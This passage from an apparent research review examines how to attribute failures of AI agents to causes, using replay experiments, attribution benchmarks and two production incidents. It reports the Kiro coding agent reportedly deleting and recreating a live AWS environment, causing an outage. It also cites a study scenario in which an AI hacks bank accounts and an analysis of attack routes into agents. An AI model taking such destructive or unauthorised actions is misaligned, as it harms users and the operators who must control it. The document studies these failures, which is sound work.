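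Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs in reset repositories and 36.5% in inherited ones, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the prompt. The difference grew along the chain. GPT-5.5 fixed about the same share of first bugs in both (61.2% and 62.5%), but it fixed 75.9% of third bugs in reset repositories and 28.2% in inherited ones.

In a third condition, the agent kept its transcript from the earlier bugs as well as the inherited code. The average was 36.9%, so the transcript hardly helped, although GPT-5.5 alone gained about five points. Jin and colleagues point out that a longer history can't undo damage already in the files.

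They also looked for individual failures caused by inherited code. In runs with the plain transcript, agents failed to fix 663 later bugs in inherited repositories, and the same agent had fixed 318 of these (48%) in a reset repository. Chance probably accounts for some of the 318, since an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next even when nothing has changed.

Even where the inherited code did cause the failure, the earlier fix was not always a mistake. In one chain, the developers' fix changed five files. The agent changed only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed because it relied on changes to the other three. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to a single shared file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. They acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody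 could have inferred from the earlier reports. A repair engineer would still want to know about the missing changes, but it is hard to say that the agent had a duty to make them.

### Four ways to edit a history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history to support the claim by restoring a run to an intermediate point and continuing it with only the history changed. They also ask for a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs match a reference run when nothing has been edited. None of the replay studies they examined reported this rate.

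Their own attempt to learn from finished runs shows why they want this. In a set of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful ones reached the agent through a response from a simulated online service, and the rest through files, stored memories or tool descriptions. But the benchmark's designers had put 84.6% of all the attack tasks in service responses, so the high share doesn't show that this route is especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data can't show whether service responses are more or less dangerous than the other routes.

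They name four kinds of edit, which would apply to the refund agent as follows.

| Edit | In the refund case | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Correct the false note | Whether the error mattered |
| Provenance swap | Keep the wording but present it as a customer's message | Whether the source mattered |
| Placebo history | Replace old notes with harmless text of the same length | Whether the content mattered, or only the length |
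| Counterfactual injection | Add the false note to a run that never had it | Whether the note can produce the failure |

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repaired the histories of a chatbot with long-term memory. They planted a false statement in the third turn of a 15-turn conversation and made repairs three turns later. Without a repair, the false statement appeared in answers to direct questions 17.8 percentage points more often than in clean conversations. Repairing the dialogue removed 27.5% of this effect, repairing the memory removed 70.2%, and repairing both removed 98.3%. The effects of the separate repairs add up to nearly the effect of the joint repair, so the Shapley values are close to the single-repair figures, at 70.5% for the memory and 27.8% for the dialogue.

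This may overstate the role of memory, because Xiao and colleagues kept only conversations in which the false statement had reached the store. The error gradually disappeared when a model rewrote the whole memory after each turn, but persisted when the store kept every exchange as a separate entry. It also faded faster from ordinary answers than from answers to direct questions, so an outcome check on ordinary answers could pass an agent whose memory was still wrong.

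Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested provenance swaps with wrong claims such as 5 × 16 = 96. After each claim appeared in the model's own reasoning, they repeated it verbatim as a user's message, a tool result or a memory entry, and asked the model to audit the work. The most effective label in each setting raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

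The baseline did not repeat the claim, so part of the increase comes from setting the claim apart. Chen and colleagues found that both this separation and the claim's new source contributed. Comparing two external labels avoids this problem because both repeat the claim. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the claim in 3.3% of cases when it was labeled a tool result and in 86.7% when it was labeled a memory entry. The swap did not improve final answers, because models often worked out the right result without mentioning the error. Models adopted the wrong claim at most 3.3% of the time unless the prompt told them to trust it without checking. In the refund case, the model's trust in the note may therefore depend on how the scaffold labels the note and what it tells the model about memory.

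In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play repeated games in which each player gains by cheating a cooperative partner. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the players saw more past rounds. To test whether length or content was responsible, they always showed 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, a placebo history. In one game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when shown its real history and, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 97.4% of the time when shown the placebo. Weaker models recovered less.

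The length of the history therefore can't explain the collapse. But some of the increase may come from the good example in the records of perfect cooperation, and not from the removal of bad memories. The games do avoid the problem of the ticked box, since the payoffs in each round don't depend on earlier rounds and the past affects play only through what the players remember.

### Summaries at 590 points

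When a scaffold replaces part of a long conversation with a summary, the summary can introduce errors that no model decision in the original run contained. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, examined 590 such replacements in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. For each one, they restored the state of the applications and continued the run several times from the original text and several times from the summary, for up to five actions each. Across the 4,640 continuations, those from the summary had an average of 0.108 more blocked or failed actions at the first step, or about one extra in nine runs. After five actions, the difference was 0.509 per run, counting repeated actions as well.

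Blocked and repeated actions hinder an agent, but it can recover from them. In a follow-up, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had the agent finish the task nine times with each of 197 replacements and nine times without it. Only 11 replacements lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Of the 67 replacements in runs that had originally failed, 43 made no difference, and of the 130 in runs that had succeeded, 27 lowered the success rate.

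Chance could explain many of those 27. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time with or without the summary, and is run nine times each way, there is still a one-in-three chance that it will succeed less often with the summary. The 11 large drops are much harder to explain this way. So a summary's presence in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure, though a few summaries do turn likely successes into likely failures.

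Min and colleagues prove that the expected losses at the individual replacements add up exactly to the total loss from compressing the history. They measure each loss with the earlier summaries in place and the later ones switched off. This splits the total in one fixed order, like repairing the messages before changing the policy in the payment case, so a different order could assign the losses differently.

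### Five copies that agree and are all wrong

The 590-point study rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded actions from the start. It checked that both versions used the same list of actions, but not that they reached the same state. The rebuilt states may well have been right, since Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no mismatches in a few short AppWorld tests of their own. But they also found that AppWorld could silently keep using an old copy of the database in working memory after a restore.

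They then tested snapshots directly, on 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. They saved each state, restored it into five fresh processes started with the same random seed as the original run, and compared what happened next. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

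A seed determines a sequence of random numbers. The original run had already used some of them before the snapshot, but the snapshot did not record how many. All five copies therefore restarted the sequence from the beginning, so they had the same tool failures as one another but different ones from those in the rest of the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position in the sequence as well, every copy matched the original in all 24 states. Rebuilding the state by rerunning the recorded actions also worked every time.

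Comparing the copies with each other would not have caught any of these faulty restorations. Comparing final results would also have missed them, because the program retried each failed call until it succeeded and its final grade never changed. The mismatch did no practical harm here, but a language model that stops after one failed call could easily end up with a different result. Nobody has measured how often such a mismatch changes what a language model does.

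If an investigator starts the edited and unedited runs from the same faulty copy, the comparison is still valid for that copy. It can show that deleting the note prevents a refund in some state of the shop. Only a match with the original run shows that the refund happened in that state.

### When the model runs on someone else's server

An exact match is often impossible with a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent repeated requests with the same seed to a model on another company's server, and none of the four comparable pairs of answers matched. All 34 calls matched on a server they controlled. Four pairs is a small sample, but the result agrees with the larger tests of nondeterminism.

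Their alternative is to compare success rates. The investigator continues the restored run many times without edits and checks that its success rate is within a preset margin of a reference run's rate. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test could miss a large mismatch. The reference rate would usually have to come from rerunning the recorded actions, because a failure that has already happened supplies only one continuation. The investigator then compares many edited runs with many unedited ones.

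Comparing versions of an agent's history takes many runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have outlined, but not yet run, an experiment with 288 restored states and three continuations for each version of the history. They estimate that it could detect effects of 8 to 10 percentage points, but that showing two rates are within five points of each other would require the equivalent of about 1,500 independent pairs.

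Rates can still be used to estimate whether a single failure depended on the false note. Suppose the restored agent pays the refund in 90% of runs with the note and 10% without it. At most 10 of every 90 refunds paid with the note could have happened without it, so the probability that this refund depended on the note is at least 89%. If deleting the note lowers the rate only to 60%, the same reasoning gives a probability between 33% and 44%. The note would then clearly raise the risk of a refund, but this refund would more likely than not have been paid anyway.

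## Naming the decisive step, scored by labels and by replays

Careful replays take many runs, and most failed agents leave no state to restore, so researchers on failure attribution have mostly had a person or a language model read the transcript and name the step that made the run fail. A model scores well by naming the same step as a human did. In 2026, several groups began checking such diagnoses by replay.

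### A but-for test with a tie-break

Zhang, Yin and colleagues set the pattern in 2025 with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Annotators labelled each run with its decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have rescued the run:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which correcting a mistake at step *t* turns failure into success.

The best accuracies in the original paper were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

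This definition applies the but-for test to each step and picks the earliest one that passes, which hides joint faults. In the maths team, for example, only the solver that misreported its answer gets the label, because it acted before the aggregator. In the refund that began with a false note, the label depends on where the log starts. If the log covers only the day of the refund, the earliest correctable step is retrieving the note rather than writing it a month earlier.

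The label leaves out redundant faults. In the refund with a stale note and a faulty lookup tool, correcting either input alone doesn't change the outcome, so the first step that passes the test is the model's decision to pay. The label therefore attributes the whole failure to the model. It also can't include the missing approval step, because it covers only what an agent did.

### Newer models and planted errors

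The 14.2% figure is out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models released in 2026 on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra named the labelled step in 52.4% of the shorter runs, from automatically generated teams, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the longer runs, from hand-built teams. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent, with 66.7% on the shorter runs and 82.1% on the longer ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the order of the models could easily be due to chance.

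*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor with 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, gets its labels differently, by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step, injecting an error there and letting the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the collection to train a diagnostic method, this process keeps only the runs that then fail. Zhang and colleagues made some of AgenTracer's training labels in much the same way.

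These labels rest on an experiment instead of a reader's opinion, which is an improvement, but one changed outcome could still be due to chance. If an agent continued from that step without any error would fail 20% of the time, a fifth of harmless injections would also be followed by a failed run and wrongly labeled as its cause. The label can also be incomplete, since a later component may have been responsible for catching the error. *DeFA* (2026), which tests another attribution method on 300 of these runs, notes that some of them have several acceptable answers.

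Injected errors can also leave cues. The agent didn't produce the faulty step, so the step may not fit its context, as when a search agent's documents contained the name "Chris Harrison" instead of "East Timor". A model could learn to spot such mismatches without learning anything about what causes failures.

### Experts who mark different steps

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that a failure has one correct label. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, they hired three experts to read 289 failed runs and mark every step that helped cause the failure. Of the marked steps, 56.1% were marked by one expert, 27.8% by two and only 16.2% by all three. Experts disagree partly because they expect different strategies. If an agent starts by writing code, an expert who would have searched the web first sees a mistake, while another sees a reasonable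 plan.

MP-Bench therefore ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model on how well its ranking matches, with 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on runs from automatically generated teams, where random guessing scored 0.31, and 0.44 on runs from hand-built teams, where guessing scored 0.13. In and colleagues conclude that models only seemed bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

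That is probably part of the explanation, but the new score also gives credit for a step that only one expert marked, and that expert may have been wrong. Some of the disagreement is between experts who marked different halves of a joint fault, and they are both right about the causes. Some is about whether the agent should have searched first, and a replay can't settle what the agent should have done.

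People agree more when the question is narrower. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to identify the earliest step in each failed run that showed an actionable problem. All three picked the same step in 73.9% of 536 failures. *Verifying the Verifiers* covers a coarser question, including whether the agent or a defective task was at fault in a software benchmark. Agreement among human annotators was 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best language-model judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.83, while weaker judges too often attributed the agent's failures to the task.

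### Rules that never read the run

A method can also score well because the labels tend to fall at the same position in each run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests rules that ignore what happened in a run. On three sets of τ-bench failures, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and none of the tested methods that used the content of the runs did as well.

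They had labelled these sets themselves, marking the first action after which even a perfect agent could no longer complete the task. If there was no such action, by convention they marked the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 contained an action that made the task impossible, and on such failures the last-step rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

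Canale and Soulis cite the 67–96% as a weakness of existing attribution benchmarks in general, but those figures don't apply to Who&When, where the best positional rule identifies the right step in 12% of the hand-built runs and 16% of the others. That is still about as accurate as the language model in the original Who&When paper, which scored 14.2% after reading the runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting only the gain over the best positional rule, and several later systems clearly beat that rule on Who&When.

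The same concern applies to a result based on language models' internal activations. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to pick out the labelled step from a model's activations as it read a run. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe found the step in 47.6% of the short runs and 28.6% of the long runs, compared with 14.3% and 7.1% for the best of three prompting methods. They then strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attend to the labelled step and the parts that write the answer, which raised the accuracy of the model's own answers on the short runs to 30.2%.

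They conclude that models encode the answer but fail to express it. But the comparison favours the probes, because only the probes were trained on Who&When labels. A probe may have learned where annotators tend to put their labels, or what sort of wording they object to. The seven models were also small, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the best prompted models of 2026 were more accurate than any of the probes. No one has tested whether a frontier model's activations hold a better diagnosis than its answer.

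### Labels checked against the agent's chances

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured whether anything goes wrong at the steps that readers label. They restored a coding agent to successive points in a failed run and continued it many times from each one. The chance of success from a given point is called its prefix value, *V*, and each step is responsible for the drop across it:

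Δ*ₜ* = *V*(before step *t*) − *V*(after step *t*).

A failed run ends with *V* = 0, so the drops add up to the chance of success the agent had at the start.

This subtraction solves a problem from Mahale's four-step chain, where resampling an inert step seemed to have an effect because the later steps also changed. In Mahale's main run, the expected severity of the failure starts at 0.5 and is still 0.5 after the inert first step. It rises to 0.95 after the retrieval, stays there after the second inert step and reaches 1 after the tool call. The four steps are therefore responsible for 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05, with the inert steps at zero even though the reruns use fresh randomness throughout.

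Shen and colleagues applied the method to 47 failed runs of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, using 15,576 continuations. Four OpenAI models read the runs and marked a total of 162 first mistakes. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's estimated chance of success did not drop. Some small drops must have gone unnoticed, because many of these estimates used only 16 continuations on each side of the step. With so few, a true drop from 40% to 30% would look like no drop about a third of the time. But 43 of the 162 marks came after the agent had already lost almost all chance of success.

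GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, much as other judges named a culprit for factory accidents that had none. A human annotator reported a mistake in only one of the ten runs. But the human was not much better at finding drops, since Shen and colleagues found no drop at five of the ten human labels they tested.

Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers (including those that reported no mistake) named the step with the largest drop. This standard is harsh because the agent's chances fell gradually over many steps in 30 of the 47 runs, and in simulations even the full replay procedure identified the exact step only 28% of the time.

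The largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit in 35 of the 47 runs. In one run, a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none in 32. The judges more often marked the later edit that implemented the wrong idea.

In all 47 runs, Shen and colleagues found a point after which the agent would almost never succeed. Naagarajan and Streif found one in only 11% of their failures, because they asked whether a perfect agent could still have finished the task. An engineer needs the first kind of point to decide when to restart this agent, and the second to decide whether a stronger model could take over.

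Prefix values can't explain a failure that was certain from the start. If a lookup tool gives the wrong date every time, the agent's chance of success is zero before its first step, and no step can lower it. Shen and colleagues had to select tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, which left 21 of 150 tasks.

### When a rerun succeeds by luck

When agents fail a task nearly every time, replacing an action with a better one can help explain the failure, provided the investigator allows for luck. To measure how often luck alone rescues a run, Luan and colleagues took 536 failures by three kinds of agent team on web tasks and reran them from the beginning without guidance. Within three attempts, 6.9% succeeded. The rate was no higher when the agents first reflected on their failed answer (4.3%) or received a critic's comments (3.7%).

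Successful runs can also fail by chance when repeated. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Some failed runs passed on a rerun without being repaired. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the web pages the agents retrieved didn't contain the observations. In one rerun, the agents guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the outcome check accepted it.

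Luan and colleagues then used their replay tool, SymTrace, to restore a run up to a suspicious step and continue from there with an instruction about what looked wrong. One such attempt per failed run rescued 20.1% of the failures. Intervening once at a random step, without information about symptoms, rescued 3.7%, and intervening at the last step rescued 1.3%. The choice of step and the instruction changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

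### One replacement action and a placebo

ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis's October 2026 benchmark, separates diagnosis from luck more strictly. Its agents refund late deliveries, handle product recalls and correct stock records in the back office of a simulated shop. A diagnosing model reads a whole run, is told that the run failed, and must name one step and one replacement action. It can't pass advice to the agent, because the benchmark discards or shortens free text in the action.

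The software restores the shop to its state before that step and checks that every earlier observation comes out the same. It then carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues alone, five times. A placebo replays the agent's original action at the same step, followed by five more continuations. The score is

repair effect = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

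The 62 failures in the test are repeatable. In each case, the agent failed at least two of three separate attempts at the task, and it succeeded in at most one of five continuations when restarted before its first irreversible action with nothing changed.

In one 44-step run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The outcome check found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email. The 13 diagnosing models proposed these changes:

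| Step and replacement | Models | Success after replacement | Success after placebo | Repair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43: send a different email | 7 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| 43: send a different email | 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | +60 |
| 34: look up one order | 2 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| 34: look up another order | 1 | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| 42: refund a larger amount | 1 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

The placebo at step 42 succeeded three times because it repeated a refund and then let the agent write a new email. At step 43, the placebo resent the old email, and the agent recovered only once. Without a placebo at the same step, a useless change at step 42 could have appeared to repair 60% of runs.

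Over all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the largest average effect, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the smallest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the benchmark doesn't establish a ranking. Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to +47.4 at its maximum reasoning effort, but Canale and Soulis did not run the larger Claude models at that level.

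How often a model agreed with the others was a poor guide to its repair effect. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but came eighth by repair effect. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to always choose the last step, its repair effect fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which one action can't undo. A model that correctly identified two redundant faults would score zero on such a run, because it is allowed to correct only one.

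### Why a rescue need not reveal the cause

In the compensation run, looking up an order at step 34 scored +60, even though the refunds that followed in the real run passed the outcome check. Restarting at step 34 makes the agent work out several refunds again, and the placebo's five failures suggest that the agent usually gets something wrong when it does. The extra lookup made the agent more reliable from step 34 onward, probably by helping it with those refunds, but the recorded failure came from the email at step 43.

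A harmless step can also be an opportunity for repair. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5, lists some orders at step 20 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Reading the policy at step 20 instead could rescue the run. Step 20 would then pass the but-for test, because a different action there would have prevented the failure, even though listing orders was not a mistake. The Who&When definition excludes step 20 by requiring a mistake, but then someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. Canale and Soulis accept any step where a change rescues the run, and they say their score measures effective intervention rather than root cause.

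The benchmark also limits a diagnosing model to replacing the agent's actions. In the refund case with the stale note and the faulty lookup tool, a model could earn a full score by replacing the refund with a refusal. That would save the shop's money in that run but leave the note and the date bug in place for later customers.

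## Two production incidents that outsiders cannot replay

Canale and Soulis could restore their simulated shop to any point in a run. When an agent damages a real service, only the company running that service can do this, and everyone else has to rely on what the company and its employees disclose. The disclosures about two incidents that became public in 2026 are detailed enough to draw a causal model of each, but not to confirm all the equations.

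### An outage at Amazon Web Services

Amazon and the press agree that Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, went down in one region of mainland China in mid-December 2025. They also agree that an Amazon engineer had been using Kiro, the company's own coding agent, and had broader permissions than expected.

The rest comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to four people familiar with the outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes that report and Amazon's replies. According to the summary, engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Such changes normally require a second person's approval, but these engineers didn't need it.

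Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the interruption brief, didn't mention a deletion, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, but Amazon denies that this outage affected the cloud service. Too little information is public to analyze it.

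Three variables describe the dispute.

- *K*: Kiro deletes the environment.
- *P*: the engineer's role permits the deletion.
- *A*: nobody else has to approve it.

*F* = *K* and *P* and *A*

The value *K* = 1 depends on the newspaper's unnamed sources. The equation also assumes that a narrower role would have blocked the deletion, that a second person would have refused it, and that nobody would have deleted the environment anyway. The table shows how the answer changes if one of these assumptions is wrong. Each cell gives the degree of responsibility, then the Shapley value.

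| Assumption | Kiro's deletion | Broad permissions | No second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three suppositions hold | 1, 1/3 | 1, 1/3 | 1, 1/3 |
| A reviewer would have approved | 1, 1/2 | 1, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| The engineer's normal role also allowed deletion | 1, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1/2 |
| The engineer would otherwise have deleted it by hand | 1/2, 0 | 1, 1/2 | 1, 1/2 |

If the engineer would otherwise have done the deletion by hand, Kiro preempted a manual deletion. If we hold that manual deletion at its real value (it didn't happen), Kiro's action is an actual cause with a witness of one variable. The action's Shapley value is 0 because the service goes down with or without Kiro.

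Amazon's remark about other tools is a weaker claim than this last assumption. A manual action could have caused such an outage, but that doesn't mean this engineer would have taken one. Amazon would need the stronger claim to show that Kiro's deletion was not a but-for cause.

Kiro's Shapley value also depends on how finely we divide the human side. If the broad permissions and the missing approval count as one access-control fault, Kiro's share is 1/2. If we count them separately and add the engineer's failure to stop Kiro as a third necessary human fault, the share falls to 1/4. Adding that fault is reasonable because Amazon says Kiro requests authorization before acting unless the user configures it otherwise. The engineer may have approved the deletion or turned off the authorization request, and the public accounts don't establish which. Kiro's degree of responsibility stays at 1 however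 we divide the human side.

The causes also depend on how the failure is defined. If the outcome to explain is a 13-hour outage rather than any outage, the lack of a quick way to restore the environment may be another cause. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same access reached both the live data and the recovery data. Amazon hasn't explained what slowed its own recovery.

### Choosing between two true causes

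If all three suppositions hold, "AI error" and "user error" were both but-for causes of the outage. Amazon would be wrong to say "not AI", because showing that one cause was necessary doesn't rule out another.

Which cause people name depends partly on what they consider normal. The broad permissions will seem abnormal to someone who expects coding agents to make destructive mistakes now and then, while the deletion will seem abnormal to someone who expects a coding tool to leave a live service intact. Amazon has a practical argument for naming the permissions, since narrower ones protect against any tool or careless engineer. It also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer that explanation.

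The missing approval is harder to classify. If Amazon had no rule requiring review at the time, the engineer did nothing wrong by proceeding without it, and the gap was in Amazon's procedures. The Decoder finds the new safeguards hard to reconcile with a simple user error. The safeguards suggest that Amazon thought a reviewer would have helped, but a company could also sensibly add review after a permissions mistake.

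Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people choose between causes. In one story, a user tells an AI system to make money and it hacks bank accounts. Fifty participants rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100, and the AI averaged 80.4 and the user 42.2. In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking rated the user 82 and the AI 62.2, though they thought the loss was about as likely without the user as without the AI. People can therefore judge two causes about equally necessary and still give one a larger causal role.

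Kiro's case is closer to the story in which the AI picks the means, because the engineer gave it a task and Kiro reportedly chose the deletion. A reader who knows only that would probably blame Kiro.

Ratings also changed when the story divided the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted. The user's causal rating was 25.0, compared with 50.9 when the story treated the AI as one system, although the user did the same thing in both versions. The result resembles Shapley values, where listing more necessary components on one side lowers the other side's share, although the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the bank fraud in their story is very different from an accidental deletion.

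### Three changes to Claude Code

In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was getting worse. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude studied code before changing it less often, edited straight away more often, and reasoned less deeply than before (InfoQ, 2026). These changes could easily look like the result of a worse model.

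Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* instead traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The model thought less before acting |
| Scaffold cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it again on every later turn |
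| System prompt limited the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | One evaluation fell by 3% |

None of the three changes was in force between 10 and 16 April, so they can't have caused a failure in those days unless the user was still running an older version. The clearing bug can't have caused a failure in a session that was never idle for an hour.

Suppose that on 2 April a user came back from lunch and Claude undid a repair it had made that morning. Let *E* be 1 if the effort was medium, and *C* be 1 if the bug had removed the reasoning behind the repair. Anthropic's account doesn't determine how the two combine in a particular session, so we have to assume the equation.

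| Equation | Medium effort | Clearing bug | If only the effort is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *C* | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | failure remains |
| *F* = *E* and *C* | 1, 1/2 | 1, 1/2 | failure disappears |
| *F* = *E* or *C* | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | failure remains |

Anthropic restored the effort setting three days before it fixed the bug. If either fault alone was enough to cause the failure, a user affected by both would have seen no improvement in those three days.

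The model's decision to undo the repair is also a but-for cause under all three equations. The programmer Willison (2026) nevertheless wrote that the models "were not to blame" and that three problems in the harness were. This is reasonable if we take the model's earlier behaviour as normal and ask what changed. Amazon similarly blamed the permissions rather than the agent, but Anthropic supported its account with dates, a mechanism and some experiments.

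The two companies also treated users' settings differently. Anthropic had told Claude Code's users about the new default effort level, and they could have raised it themselves, but most left it at medium. Rather than treating this as user error, Anthropic concluded that the default was wrong and changed it back.

### What the published reruns establish

Anthropic found the harmful prompt instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning a wider set of evaluations than it had used before release. The instruction set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

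A drop of that size is weak evidence that the instruction caused any particular failure. If the instruction lowered the success rate from 80% to 77% and never turned a failure into a success, only 3 of every 23 failures in those four days (13%) depended on it.

Anthropic adds that the instruction did its damage in combination with other prompt changes, so the 3% might not hold for a different prompt.

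Another rerun concerned the clearing bug, which had passed several human and automated code reviews. When Anthropic repeated the automated review with the other relevant code repositories available, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Suppose the original review used Opus 4.6 without those repositories. Then whether the missing repositories helped cause the oversight depends on whether Opus 4.7 would find the bug without them, which Anthropic doesn't report. If it would, the older model alone explains the oversight and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If it wouldn't, either the older model or the missing repositories would have been enough to cause the oversight, and each has a degree of 1/2.

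### Who holds the missing evidence

Amazon could settle most of the Kiro dispute. The agent's session log should show whether Kiro proposed the deletion and whether the engineer approved it. Rerunning Kiro with narrower permissions in a copy of the environment would show whether the deletion fails or Kiro finds another way to do it. Amazon could also show the plan to engineers who don't know what happened and see how many approve it. Replaying the agent can't reveal whether the engineer would have deleted the environment by hand. The best evidence on that would be records of how engineers handled similar problems before Kiro.

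Outsiders can get this only if Amazon publishes it or the law gives them access. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* reports both accounts without endorsing either, and the public evidence doesn't support much more than that.

A company's internal account of an incident can also change. Fortune (2026) describes a later dispute over a series of incidents at Amazon, where internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Without the underlying logs, outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion corrected an error or removed a true cause from the record.

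Claude Code's users had more evidence, since Laurenzo could study her own session files. Every affected request also included the instruction to discard older reasoning, so a log of outgoing requests would have exposed the bug. But even with full access, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm it. An experiment on its internal servers and a change to how the program displays reasoning made the bug harder to reproduce, and many employees weren't using the public build. A user who reran an old task today would face a similar problem, with less information about what had changed.

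### Changing one component at a time

A company that holds all the records can do better than outsiders. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for a food-delivery business in seven regions. After confirming a failure, the system replays the conversation where feasible, varying the model, the written instructions, and the tools or scaffold separately. If it can't isolate the cause, the case keeps a "multi-cause" or "unknown" label.

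The labels matter because only the model's failures become training data, while engineers repair the other components. If other failures were included, the model might learn to work around a broken tool. Before attributing a failure to the model, the system checks whether the error recurs with the same context and working tools. A change to the instructions around the time of a failure does not prove that the instructions caused it. Similarly, complaints about Claude Code may coincide with one of Anthropic's changes without being caused by it.

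One failure from August 2026 shows why the label can be difficult to assign. A customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for an order from one merchant, but the order was never confirmed. A tool that identifies the relevant order returned an old one from a different merchant, and the agent reported on that old order. The customer corrected the agent. The agent acknowledged the correction in words, but the tool returned the old order again and the agent's confirmation card showed it. The customer clicked "confirm", and the conversation ended with a transfer to a human.

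It would help to replay the incident twice, once with the right order and the same model, and once with the wrong order and a model that follows the rule against reusing a rejected order. If each change prevents the failure on its own, the tool and the model are joint faults with a degree of 1 each. If only correcting the tool prevents it, the model's mistake was not a but-for cause. Jiang and colleagues don't give the final label, but their procedure sends a case to engineers when the earliest defect lies in a tool, even if the model makes a mistake later. The tool's wrong answer came before the model's first wrong reply, so this case would probably go to the engineers.

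Without the customer's click, the wrong order would not have been recorded as confirmed, so the click was also a but-for cause of that record. Few people would call the click user error, because the customer had already corrected the agent and could expect the card to show the right order.

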